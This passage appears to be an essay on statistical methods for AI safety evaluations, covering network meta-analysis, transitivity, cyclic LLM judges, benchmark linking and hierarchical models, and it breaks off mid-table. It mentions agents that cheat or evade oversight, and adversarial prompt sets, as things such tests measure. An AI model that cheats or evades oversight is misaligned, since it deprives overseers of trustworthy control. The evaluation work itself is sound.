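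*In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) treats each task as a study, as a safety evaluator would. It measured how adding ten worked examples to a prompt changed accuracy. On average, accuracy fell 12.8 points on economics tasks (I² = 91%) and rose 13.1 points on geoscience tasks (I² = 95%). On chemistry tasks, it fell by an average of 5.3 points, which chance could explain because the examples helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

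*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, is the closest match to a meta-analysis of a model's safety-related behaviour. It measured attitudes to risk by offering models a choice between a guaranteed amount and an even chance of a larger or smaller one. The researchers varied the guaranteed amount to find the point at which each model switched, and put this on a scale where 0.5 means indifference to risk and lower values mean caution. The study covered 21 settings, including token games, medical policy and decisions about an AI system's own autonomy, and computed a random-effects mean for each model.

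Their design adjusts for one moderator before pooling, the size and spread of the sums at stake. These differed between settings, so the researchers also gave the models bare gambles with no story attached. For three of the models, Q across the four most extreme of these gambles was between 9.9 and 85.8, while chance alone would give about 3. GLM-5.2, for example, became much more cautious as the stakes rose. The researchers fitted a regression on size and spread for each model, then subtracted its predictions to isolate the effect of the story.

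The stories made Claude Opus 5 more cautious on average, with a mean effect of −0.094 (confidence interval −0.150 to −0.038). But in the eight token games, its answers stayed within 0.04 of the prediction. Nine of the 13 realistic scenarios made it more cautious, and the scenario about its own autonomy had an effect of −0.44, nearly five times the mean. An evaluator who used the average to predict how the model would handle a decision about its own autonomy would be far off. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that choices between gambles may not predict whether a model cheats or evades oversight when it works as an agent.

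## Comparing models that took different tests

The comparison of A and C in the last section required both models to have taken all four tests. Real tables have gaps, because different organisations test different models at different times and often don't rerun old models on new benchmarks.

Suppose nobody had tested C on harmful requests. Averaging each model's available results would give C 97.0, well ahead of B at 88.75 and A at 86.0. C's average was 88.0 with all four results, so leaving out the two tests on which it does worst raises its average by nine points. Using only the tests that all three models took would be fairer, but it would discard A's and B's results on harmful requests.

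Medical researchers have the same problem when many drugs treat one illness and no trial compares them all. They often use network meta-analysis, which compares treatments only within each trial and then links the trials through the treatments they share. Evaluators could link safety tests in the same way, but the method relies on an assumption that can easily fail for safety tests.

### Comparing two models through a third

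Chaimani, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Undertaking network meta-analyses*, a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook, explain the method with an example about dietary advice. Some trials compare dietitians with doctors, and others compare dietitians with nurses. No trial compares doctors with nurses, but the benefit of doctors over nurses should equal the benefit of doctors over dietitians plus the benefit of dietitians over nurses. An estimate of this kind is called an indirect comparison. For three models,

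d(A, C) = d(A, B) + d(B, C),

where d(A, C) is A's lead over C in log-odds.

Suppose one laboratory gave the first set of harmful requests in the invented table to A and B, and another gave the second set to B and C. On the first set, A passed 98% and B 90%, a lead of 1.69 for A. On the second, B passed 88% and C 78%, a lead of 0.73 for B. Adding the two leads gives an indirect estimate of 2.42 for A's lead over C. In the full table, A's lead over C is 2.51 on the first set and 1.91 on the second, so the estimate is reasonable.

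It is also less precise than a direct comparison, because the variances add up:

variance(A, C) = variance(A, B) + variance(B, C).

With 200 items per test, the variance of the indirect estimate is 0.31 + 0.08, or 0.39. Its standard error is 0.62, compared with 0.54 and 0.40 for direct comparisons of A and C on the two tests. In *Methodologies for network meta-analysis of randomised controlled trials*, Doleman, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in which every trial has a variance of 1. Two trials linked through a common treatment give an indirect estimate with a variance of 2, whereas two trials that compare the treatments directly give a combined estimate with a variance of 0.5. The indirect comparison would need four times as much data for the same precision.

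This method uses only comparisons made within a study, where both models face the same items and the same judge, so it never compares A's 98% directly with C's 78%. If the second test is harder for every model by the same amount in log-odds, the extra difficulty cancels out. Averaging the available results loses this protection. Chaimani and colleagues warn against the medical equivalent, which is to pool all the patients who received each treatment and compare the groups as if they had come from one large trial.

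A network meta-analysis does this for many treatments at once. The analyst picks one treatment as a reference, estimates the difference between it and each of the others, and calculates every remaining comparison by subtraction. If a pair has both direct and indirect evidence, the analyst averages the two estimates, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. For example, a direct estimate with variance 1 and an indirect estimate with variance 2 combine into an estimate with variance 0.67. The only technical requirement is that the network is connected, meaning that a chain of shared treatments links every pair.

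### The transitivity assumption

If the network is connected, the calculation always produces a number, but the number is valid only under the transitivity assumption. The assumption is that the studies comparing A with B and those comparing B with C don't differ in anything that would change the comparisons. (It concerns the studies and is unrelated to whether a ranking contains a cycle.) In network meta-analysis, moderators such as the patients' age are usually called effect modifiers.

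Doleman and colleagues use two painkillers to illustrate the problem. Compared with a placebo, gabapentin reduces patients' use of morphine by 10 mg and lidocaine by 15 mg, so the indirect comparison favours lidocaine by 5 mg. But both drugs save more morphine in patients who would otherwise be in more pain. If the gabapentin trials enrolled patients at high risk of pain and the lidocaine trials enrolled patients at low risk, the difference in risk could add 5 mg to gabapentin's apparent benefit and make the two drugs look equally good, although lidocaine is better.

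The number of attempts can do the same in a safety test. In a new example, model A helps with a harmful request on 1% of attempts, B on 2% and C on 4%. If every request is equally hard and attempts are independent, the repeated-attempt formula gives their failure rates for 50 attempts.

| | One attempt | Best of 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| A's failure rate | 1% | 39.5% |
| B's failure rate | 2% | 63.6% |
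| C's failure rate | 4% | 87.0% |
| A's lead over B (log-odds) | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| B's lead over C (log-odds) | 0.71 | 1.34 |
| A's lead over C (log-odds) | **1.42** | **2.33** |

One study compares A with B on a single attempt, and another compares B with C on the best of 50. The indirect estimate of A's lead over C is then about 2.05 (the sum before rounding), which is wrong for both conditions. It implies that C's odds of failing are 7.8 times A's, when the true figure is 4.1 on one attempt and 10.3 on 50. If the studies had swapped conditions, the estimate would have been 1.70. Larger samples would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't correct the estimate.

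Repetition raises failure rates and also widens the gaps between the models. The widening is a problem because it makes repetition an effect modifier, whereas a change that raised every model's log-odds of failure equally would cancel out.

### Other ways to state the assumption

Medical researchers treat several ways of stating the transitivity assumption as interchangeable. Spineli, Kalyvas and colleagues (2024) list them in *Low awareness of the transitivity assumption in complex networks of interventions*. Each suggests a different check on safety tests.

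The linking treatment has to be the same in both sets of trials. Chaimani and colleagues give an example where it differs, with patients seeing the dietitian weekly in one set and monthly in the other. A model can also change between studies while keeping its name, since developers update the systems behind their services. If B improved between the two studies, comparing A with C through B adds that improvement to A's lead over C.

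Any patient should also be able, in principle, to receive any of the treatments in a single trial. Chaimani and colleagues describe a network of four cancer drugs in which one drug is only for stage II patients and two others are only for stage I. The fourth drug suits both groups and connects the network, but no doctor would ever choose among all four for the same patient. Similarly, a model that can't use tools has no meaningful result on an agent test, even if another model took both that test and the same chat tests.

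When a trial leaves out a treatment, the reason must also be unrelated to how well the treatment works. Safety results may not meet this condition if developers choose which benchmarks to report. Suppose two models each have a 90% chance of passing any item on four tests of 200 items each, and one developer publishes only the test on which its model did best against the other. The published lead will average about 3 percentage points, although the models are equally safe. An evaluator who links that result to others will carry the error into every comparison that relies on it.

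Ades, Welton and colleagues (2024), in *Twenty years of network meta-analysis*, think this list makes the method sound more fragile than it is. They argue that it needs only one assumption, exchangeability, which ordinary meta-analysis needs too. They also reject the common advice to prefer direct evidence, because if the direct estimates are unbiased, their sum must be too. This holds only if the estimates measure the same quantity. In the example with 50 attempts, the sum is wrong even though each study's estimate is correct for its own conditions.

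Ades and colleagues are more concerned about the small number of studies. They imagine an unrecognised effect modifier that is present in half of all trials, so that a treatment's effect is 2 in those trials and 1 in the others. The average effect is 1.5, but a single trial, however large, will be off by 0.5. The expected error falls to 0.25 with two trials and about 0.12 with ten. Likewise, if half of all safety studies used one attempt and half used 50, and none recorded the number, A's average lead over C would be 1.87 and any single study would be off by 0.46. Ades and colleagues cite a review of 201 medical networks in which the median number of studies per direct comparison was only 1.3.

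They therefore recommend defining treatments narrowly, so that different doses of a drug count as different treatments. A safety evaluator could likewise enter "model B with its filters on" and "model B with its filters off" as two separate models.

### Recording what could change a comparison

To judge the assumption, an evaluator needs a table of each study's potential effect modifiers. At least six matter for safety tests.

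| Feature | What to record | How it could change the gap between two models |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Number per request, and how they become one verdict | Repetition can widen or narrow the gap |
| Judge | Model, version, instructions, and error rates for each tested model | The judge may wrongly flag one model's style more often |
| System prompt | Full text of the standing instructions given to the model | One model may follow a safety instruction that another ignores |
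| Tools | Web access, running code, sending messages | Tools add more risk in models that can use them well |
| Safeguards | Which filters outside the model were on | Turning filters off hurts a model that depends on them most |
| Date | Month of the test and exact model version | Developers fix known weaknesses and attackers find new ones |

The next table has one row per study, with the values of these features in columns. The studies are invented. The first two are from the example above, and the third adds a model D.

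| Study | Models | Attempts | Judge | System prompt | Tools | Safeguards | Month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | 1 | First | None | None | On | January |
| 2 | B, C | 50 | Second | None | None | On | September |
| 3 | C, D | 1 | First | None | Browser | Off | May |

A chain of shared models links A to D, so software would readily estimate A's lead over D. But at least three features change at every link. With one study per pair, the evaluator also can't estimate how much each feature matters, because the attempts, the judge and the date all changed together in study 2.

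### Checking direct against indirect evidence

If a study has compared A with C directly, the evaluator can check whether its result agrees with the indirect estimate. Statisticians call this agreement consistency or coherence. To check it, the evaluator subtracts one estimate from the other and takes the square root of the sum of their variances to get the standard error of the difference.

Chaimani and colleagues show such a check for a network of treatments to prevent strokes and other vascular events. For one pair, the direct estimate was −0.45 and the indirect estimate was −0.32. The difference, −0.14 after rounding, had a standard error of 0.13 and was not statistically significant. But its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.39 to 0.11, so the two estimates could differ by almost as much as the effect itself. Chaimani and colleagues therefore caution that a non-significant result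 is not evidence of agreement.

The check is even weaker when failures are rare. Suppose a third study compared A with C on one attempt, and all three studies used 200 requests. The true gap between the direct and indirect estimates is 0.63, but its standard error is about 1.2, mainly because A would fail only about twice in each study. The check would detect the problem roughly 8% of the time, barely above its 5% false-alarm rate. For an 80% chance of detecting it, each study would need nearly 6,000 requests. It would take much less work to read the methods sections and notice that one study used 50 attempts.

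### What medicine learned

Medical researchers have often relied on the statistical check instead of that kind of reading. Spineli, Kalyvas and colleagues examined 721 systematic reviews that used network meta-analysis, 361 from before a reporting guideline came out in 2015 and 360 from after. Seven researchers extracted the data in pairs, with the members of each pair working independently.

| | Before the guideline | After the guideline |
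|---|---|---|
| Defined transitivity | 36% | 24% |
| Assessed it by comparing or reasoning about the studies | 12% | 11% |
| Assessed it with statistical methods | 40% | 54% |
| Reported both a plan to assess it and the results | 53% | 70% |

Reporting improved after the guideline, but the share of reviews that explained the assumption fell. Researchers reported a conclusion about whether it held in only 265 of the 721 reviews. They found it plausible in 145, doubted it in 43 and said they had too little data to judge in 77. They decided against doing the network meta-analysis in only four of the 120 reviews where they doubted the assumption or couldn't judge it. The survey measured what the reviews reported, so some researchers may have considered the assumption without writing about it.

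In *An empirical study on 209 networks of treatments*, Spineli (2024) tried to measure how often the assumption is doubtful. The study used published networks from 1999 to 2015 and calculated how much their trials differed in recorded features such as patients' ages or the length of treatment. For a numerical feature, the dissimilarity between two trials is the difference between their values divided by the feature's range across the network. For a categorical feature, it is 0 if the trials match and 1 if they don't. The average over all features is Gower's dissimilarity, a score from 0 to 1.

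In the invented table of safety studies, studies 1 and 2 differ completely on attempts, judge and month but match on the other three features, so their dissimilarity is 3/6, or 0.50. Studies 1 and 3 differ on tools and safeguards and by half the range of months, so their dissimilarity is 2.5/6, or 0.42. For studies 2 and 3, it is 0.75. These scores weight all six features equally, although turning off the safeguards could matter far more than a few months' difference in date.

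Spineli then combined these scores for each pair of treatment comparisons and called a network doubtful if any pair exceeded a threshold. All 209 networks were doubtful under the stricter threshold, and 183 were under the looser one. However, the thresholds are poorly justified. No research existed on how much dissimilarity is too much, so Spineli took them from typical values of I², the measure of heterogeneity from the last section, and acknowledged that their relevance is unknown. For trials that measured deaths, the stricter threshold was below 0.001, so almost any difference between trials would exceed it. The more useful finding is that the median dissimilarity between pairs of comparisons was about 0.3.

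Tests that compare direct with indirect evidence suggest fewer problems. Doleman and colleagues cite studies that found disagreement in 14% of one set of networks and up to 20% of another. The tests' low power probably explains part of the difference from Spineli's figures, and the strict thresholds may explain much of the rest. The true share of misleading networks could be anywhere between these extremes.

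*Exploring the Transitivity Assumption in Network Meta-Analysis* (Spineli, Papadimitropoulou and Kalyvas, 2025) proposes a way to find the doubtful parts of a network. A program calculates the dissimilarity between every pair of studies, then sorts similar studies into clusters. Researchers look for "fragmented" comparisons, whose studies fall into more than one cluster, and read those studies closely. If each comparison has a cluster of its own, none is fragmented, but the network is still suspect because the comparisons have little in common.

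In a test on 27 trials of six arthritis drugs, the program put 22 trials in one cluster and five in another. The five were all trials of abatacept or rituximab, and their patients had all taken this class of drug before. None of the patients in the larger cluster had. An indirect comparison between abatacept and a drug found only in the larger cluster could therefore confuse the drug's effect with that of earlier treatment.

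The method gave less clear results for 39 trials of drugs for chronic lung disease. The measure for choosing the number of clusters pointed to 31, almost one per trial, so the researchers settled on two. Only a quarter of the pairs of comparisons counted as similar at a threshold of 0.13, but all of them did at 0.28, the threshold the researchers would have used for a subjective outcome. An evaluator can use the method to choose which studies to read first, but not to decide whether to combine them. The method also compares only recorded features, so it can't identify a safety study's system prompt as unusual if the study doesn't report it.

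### Judges whose preferences form a cycle

Some AI leaderboards rely on indirect comparisons without calling them that. In AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, a judge chooses between a model's response and one from a fixed baseline model, GPT-4-Turbo. The leaderboard ranks models by how often they beat the baseline, so it compares any two other models only through GPT-4-Turbo.

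This works if the judge's preferences are consistent, but *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found that they sometimes form a cycle. In the study, a judge compared three models' responses to the same instruction, two at a time. A cycle or a similar inconsistency occurred on 4% to 8% of instructions when the judge was GPT-4-Turbo, and on 21% to 23% when it was the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. This was partly due to position bias, the tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. But GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles on instructions where the order of the responses didn't change which one it preferred.

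Averaging over instructions removed most of the cycles. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models over the whole set of instructions, showing each pair of responses in both orders, and found no cycle between models. But the size of a win still depended on the opponent. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o split their comparisons evenly, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. If GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were equally strong against every opponent, GPT-4-Turbo would also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

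Such small gaps were enough to reorder closely matched models. When the researchers used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 resulting lists. On average, two lists agreed on 61% of the ranks. Xu and colleagues call rankings with a fixed baseline unreliable, which is fair for exact ranks. But a shift of one place affects these figures as much as a shift of ten, so they don't show that the overall order was badly wrong.

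Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every model with every other and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the results. This gives each model a strength score, and the difference between two scores predicts how often one model beats the other. After an adjustment for response length, this method raised the rank correlation with a leaderboard based on human votes from 0.950 to 0.964. To reduce the number of comparisons, they also propose a tournament that pairs closely matched models. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 would then take about five comparisons instead of 19.

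The study used two old judges and tested general helpfulness, so its percentages may not apply to current judges that assess safety. A judge that gives each response a single score, as in HELM Safety, can't produce a cycle on one request, because numbers always have a consistent order. The finding therefore matters most for safety tests that ask a judge which of two responses is more harmful.

### Linking benchmarks through shared models

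Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used shared models to put 179 models and 38 capability benchmarks on one scale. Their data contained 1,324 scores, less than a fifth of what a complete table would hold. The method now produces the Epoch Capabilities Index. It resembles item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of items:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

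Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A program searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Adding the same amount to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, so many sets of values would fit equally well. The researchers therefore fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope (α) of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%.

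In log-odds, the predicted gap between two models on a benchmark is the benchmark's slope, α, times the difference in their capabilities. If every benchmark had the same slope, the gap would be the same on all of them, as a basic network meta-analysis assumes. With different slopes, the gap can be larger on some benchmarks than on others, much as A's lead over C grew from 1.42 to 2.33 with 50 attempts. But estimating a benchmark's slope and difficulty requires at least two models whose positions on the scale are already known. The two studies in the earlier example share only B, so this method couldn't correct the error. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer so that the benchmarks would have enough models in common.

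The scale was checked against data not used to build it: the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long people need for them. Capability on the scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data. The scale therefore reflects real differences in general capability.

The method also assumes that a single number describes each model. Ho and colleagues accept that this assumption is false and made it for simplicity. The prediction errors show where it fails. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and at least one did worse on the coding benchmark. The researchers take this as weak evidence that the two developers concentrate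 on different skills.

For safety, a single number would cause larger errors, because the work on latent traits found at least two traits, and models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Suppose an evaluator fits one scale to models A, B and C from the original invented table, then adds a model that has taken only the test of harmless requests and answered 60%. The scale puts the new model next to A and predicts that it would refuse about 98% of harmful requests. But the evaluator can't tell from this one result whether the model refuses harmless requests because a crude filter reacts to certain words, in which case it may help with any harmful request that avoids them.

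Scores near the top or bottom of a benchmark cause another problem. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet. On many safety tests, by contrast, most models pass nearly everything, so these tests are poor links between other tests.

*ONEBench* (2025) ranks models even when they haven't all taken the same tests and the tests use different metrics. This makes it easier to use existing results, but the ranking can still mislead if some results are missing because they were bad.

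### What linking safety tests would require

A usable link between two safety tests would need several models that took both, ranging from weak to strong. Estimating a slope and a difficulty takes at least two models, and a third would allow a first check of whether the formula fits. Open-weight models are the best choice because anyone can run the same version years later, whereas a company may change or withdraw a model it offers only as a service. The tests should also measure the same kind of behaviour. An evaluator could reasonably try to link two tests of harmful requests on different subjects, but linking either one to a test of agent misconduct would need evidence that the same models do well on both.

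If two studies used different conditions, running the shared models under both sets of conditions would show how much the gaps between those models change. If the second study in the attempts example had recorded every attempt, the evaluator could use one-attempt rates for B and C instead, and the indirect estimate would fall from 2.05 to the correct 1.42. But if a study tested a model only with its safeguards off, its records can't show what the model would have done with them on.

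Doctors use indirect comparisons because a new trial can take years and cost millions. An evaluator with access to models A and C can often give both the same 200 requests in an afternoon, and should do that before trying to defend the assumptions behind an indirect comparison. Indirect comparison is worthwhile mainly when a developer has retired one of the models, when only selected testers have access to it, or when the owner of a test keeps the items private.

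## Fitting a hierarchical model instead of averaging

Giving two models the same test avoids the problems of an indirect comparison, but the results can still be imprecise. Agent runs are especially expensive, and *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) notes that a single task in some benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars. An evaluator who can afford only ten runs per task will often get a result 10 percentage points off the true rate.

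A hierarchical model is a statistical model fitted to all the tasks together. It has parameters for each task and for the population the tasks come from, so the estimate for a task with little data relies partly on the results of the other tasks.

### Partial pooling and shrinkage

Suppose an agent behaves safely in about 90% of its runs across many tasks, but in only five of ten runs on one of them. With no pooling, the evaluator uses only that task's runs and estimates a safe rate of 50%. Complete pooling assumes that every task has the same true rate, so the estimate is about 90%. Partial pooling gives an estimate between the two, which moves closer to the task's own result as the number of runs on that task grows.

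To calculate it, the evaluator needs to describe how true safe rates vary between tasks. We can use a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. With parameters 18 and 2, it has a mean of 0.9 and puts 95% of tasks between 0.74 and 0.99. The estimate for a task is then

(18 + safe runs) / (20 + all runs).

The distribution has the same effect as 20 earlier runs, 18 of them safe. After ten real runs, the task's own result gets a third of the weight and the population average gets two thirds. After 100 runs, the task's own result gets five sixths.

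| Result on the task | No pooling | Complete pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 safe runs of 10 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.933 |
| 5 safe runs of 10 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.767 |
| 50 safe runs of 100 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.567 |

Statisticians call this pull towards the average shrinkage. It corrects for the bad luck in the worst of many results. If an agent has a true safe rate of 90% on each of 20 tasks and gets ten runs on each, its lowest observed rate will average about 0.70. Partial pooling would raise that 0.70 to 0.83, which is closer to the true 0.90.

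In Bayesian statistics, the distribution of what is plausible before seeing the data is called the prior, and the updated distribution is called the posterior. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains 95% of the posterior. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) provides similar formulas for graded results, such as a judge's ratings on several levels, with pass or fail as a special case. In a full hierarchical model, a program estimates the population's distribution from all the tasks, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose 18 and 2. The estimate for each task then includes the uncertainty about that distribution.

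### An equation for models, tasks and items

A safety leaderboard has several models as well as several tasks, and each task has many items. A hierarchical model for safe or unsafe responses can include all of them:

logit P(safe) = μ + α(model) + β(task) + γ(model, task) + δ(item).

The logit is the log-odds used in the earlier sections. The overall level is μ, and each other term raises or lowers the log-odds. Suppose μ is 2, a safe rate of 88%. A model with an effect of 0.5 is safer than average, at 92%. On a task that is hard for all models, with an effect of −1, its safe rate drops to 82%. If the model is also unusually weak on that task, with a model-by-task effect of −1.5, its safe rate drops to 50%.

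Each group of effects has its own distribution, usually a normal one with a mean of zero:

α ~ Normal(0, σ²model), β ~ Normal(0, σ²task), γ ~ Normal(0, σ²model×task), δ ~ Normal(0, σ²item).

The program estimates the four variances along with the effects. They are often more informative than the scores.

| Variance | What a large value means | What follows for the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Some models are safer than others on average | An overall ranking may be worthwhile |
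| Task | Some tasks are harder for every model | Raw averages mislead if models took different tasks |
| Model-by-task | Each model has its own strong and weak tasks | The ranking changes from task to task |
| Item | Items within a task differ widely | New items help more than repeated runs |

The model-by-task variance shows whether an overall ranking exists. If it is zero, every task puts the models in the same order, apart from chance. If it is large compared with the model variance, knowing which of two models is safer overall says little about which is safer on the next task. Under the normal distributions above, the chance that two randomly chosen models have the same order on a new task as they do overall is

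1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ = σmodel / √(σ²model + σ²model×task).

This probability is 85% if σmodel×task is half of σmodel, 75% if they are equal, and 60% if σmodel×task is three times as large, compared with 50% for a coin toss. For any pair of models, 2σ²model×task is the τ² of a meta-analysis, as long as all models vary equally between tasks.

A rough calculation for the original invented table, again with 200 items per test, gives a σmodel×task of about 1.3. The mean log-odds are 2.4 for A, 2.1 for B and 2.5 for C, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. Model-by-task effects and sampling error alone would typically produce a standard deviation of about 0.7 between the means. The estimated model variance is therefore zero, and the table contains no evidence of an overall ranking. Three models and four tests are very little data, but a plain average doesn't show that the ranking is unsupported.

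B also ranks last on mean log-odds, although it ranks first on the plain average of percentages. Like the geometric mean of failure rates, mean log-odds favors models with near-perfect results, and B has none. An evaluator shouldn't rank models by α just because the software reports it. The evaluator can instead use the hierarchical model to predict each model's safe rate on each task, then weight those rates according to the estimand.

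Running each item several times also lets an evaluator measure how consistent a model is. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) divides agent tests into scenarios, instances of each scenario, and repeated samples of each instance, which separates run-to-run noise from differences between tasks. Suppose an agent always behaves safely in 90% of situations and never in the rest. If an evaluator samples ten situations and runs each ten times, the estimated safe rate has a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points, but treating the 100 runs as independent would give a standard error of only 3 points.

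### Evidence from capability tests

Hierarchical models for comparing algorithms predate today's chatbots. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) compared pairs of classifiers (programs that sort data into categories) across many datasets. Analysing the datasets together gave smaller errors than the usual method of averaging each dataset's results separately.

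HiBayES is a software package for fitting hierarchical models to AI evaluations, developed by Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In the first of their three demonstrations, all on capability results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and about 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Combining all the answers would give an overall score of about 78%, since most of the questions were about reasoning. The hierarchical model put overall performance midway between the two domains. This removes the effect of test size, but so would a plain average of the two scores. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that averaging by domain first could help, but argue that it wouldn't give a reliable standard error.

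They also found that ordinary standard errors were much narrower than the hierarchical model's 95% intervals, and took this as a sign that the ordinary method is overconfident. The comparison is unfair, because one standard error on each side of an estimate gives only about a 68% interval. An ordinary 95% interval for the coding score would run from about 44% to 50%, close to the hierarchical model's 44% to 49%. Each domain had more than a thousand items, so partial pooling had little to correct.

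The second demonstration supports this reading. Luettgau and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks, each with 257 to 3,498 items. Conventional tests put GPT-4o ahead on two of them, and the hierarchical model found similar differences on the same two.

The third demonstration, which is more relevant to agent safety, used GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants, with four models and ten repeats per task. On most tasks, the models passed either every time or never, like the agent that is always unsafe in one kind of situation. A standard binomial model, which assumes a more even spread of success rates, fitted these results poorly. A beta-binomial model, in which each task has its own success rate drawn from a shared distribution, had better estimated accuracy on new data. Luettgau and colleagues recommend this version for agent evaluations. It is also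 worth trying in safety evaluations if an agent tends to cheat in either every run of a scenario or none.

One of their rules is less convincing. If one model's 95% interval lies entirely inside another's, they conclude that the two perform equally well. Suppose one model behaves safely in 9 of 10 runs and another in 800 of 1,000. With a prior that treats all safe rates as equally likely, the first model's interval runs from 0.59 to 0.98 and the second's from 0.77 to 0.82. Under this rule, they would count as equally safe, but the first interval is wide only because there were so few runs. Corani and colleagues instead calculated the probability that two classifiers are practically equivalent. A safety evaluator could do the same after deciding how large a difference must be to matter in practice.

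*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 ICML paper, compares four ways of measuring uncertainty on question-answering benchmarks and one agent benchmark. Two of them ignore the hierarchy. These are simple confidence intervals and an item-level bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling individual items from the existing data. Both gave biased estimates, which could make models look significantly different when they aren't. The third method, a cluster bootstrap, accounts for the hierarchy by resampling whole clusters of related items, but its estimates shifted substantially as the amount of data changed. The fourth, a hierarchical Bayesian model, was the most stable on the agent benchmark. Its estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's.

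Stable estimates are useful when data are scarce, but they can still be inaccurate. An estimate that always equalled the prior would be perfectly stable but would ignore the data. For a safety test, it is better to check whether estimates from a few runs predict the results of many later runs, including on the tasks where a model does worst.

NIST tested a related method, generalized linear mixed models, on the results of 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual exam). When the mixed models were well specified, their estimates of accuracy on the wider population of questions were similar to those of simpler methods but had narrower confidence intervals.

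A hierarchical model can widen or narrow uncertainty intervals, depending on what the simple method ignores. So NIST's finding that hierarchical methods reduced uncertainty doesn't necessarily conflict with the ICML paper's finding that simple methods were misleading. If items come in clusters, treating them as independent makes intervals too narrow, and a hierarchical model widens them. If the items are a fair sample of a larger population, pooling results from many models helps to estimate how much the items differ, which can narrow the interval, though this is an improvement only if the extra assumptions are right.

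NIST also showed that models can behave differently on two tasks with the same average score. The tested models scored about 83% both on word problems about tables and on logic problems about whether an argument is valid. Results on the same question were more consistent for the table problems than for the logic problems, but they varied more between questions. If these were safety tests, results like those on the table problems would suggest that a developer could look for the particular requests that cause failures and fix those failures. Results like those on the logic problems would worry a developer more if attackers can try the same request many times.

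The estimates of each question's difficulty can expose faults in a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were particularly hard for the tested models, but the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimated difficulty. The labels may be inaccurate, or the questions that are hard for people may differ from those that are hard for language models. A safety evaluator could similarly check whether models do worst on the requests that experts consider most dangerous.

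### Evidence from safety-related tests

Two 2026 studies applied hierarchical models to questions closer to safety. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) studied tests with many near-identical prompts. They used a program to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for prompts with similar meanings, and then grouped similar prompts into clusters. The data and the prior together determined the number of clusters.

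The method uses complete pooling within each cluster and no pooling between clusters. It assumes that all prompts in a cluster have the same success probability, and it gives each cluster its own flat prior, so one cluster's results don't affect the estimate for another. The overall score is the plain average across clusters, so if a benchmark has 50 versions of one attack and one version of another, both attacks count equally.

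The team tested two small language models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B, on four sets of adversarial prompts, with 25 responses to each prompt. Clustering cut the average error in predicting held-out results by 4% to 73%. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

The correction also changed how the models compared. The next table shows measured success rates on prompts about ANSI escape codes, character sequences that control a text terminal.

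| Method | Mamba-2.8B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt counted equally | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Clusters from the program that compares meanings | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Clusters that people had labelled | 0.20 | 0.23 |

Automatic clustering shrank the gap from 10 points to 2, and the human labels reversed the order. Either clustering could be wrong. Automatic clustering predicted held-out results slightly better here, and Llewellyn and colleagues suggest that rigid groups may not suit prompts with unclear boundaries. The choice also depends on the estimand, because some attacks may be far more common than others.

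The intervals average over the clusters already in the test, so they don't include uncertainty about how the model would respond to a new kind of attack. This means they can be very narrow. For Pythia-2.8B, the interval with automatic clustering was 0.24 to 0.24 after rounding.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used partial pooling in a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, all of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading language models with safety classifiers turned off. They attempted five laboratory tasks. The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three of these tasks, which 5.2% of the language model group and 6.6% of the internet-only group did.

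So few people succeeded that the trial provided little information about most tasks individually. For each task, the risk ratio below is the success rate with language models divided by the success rate without them.

| Task | Observed risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
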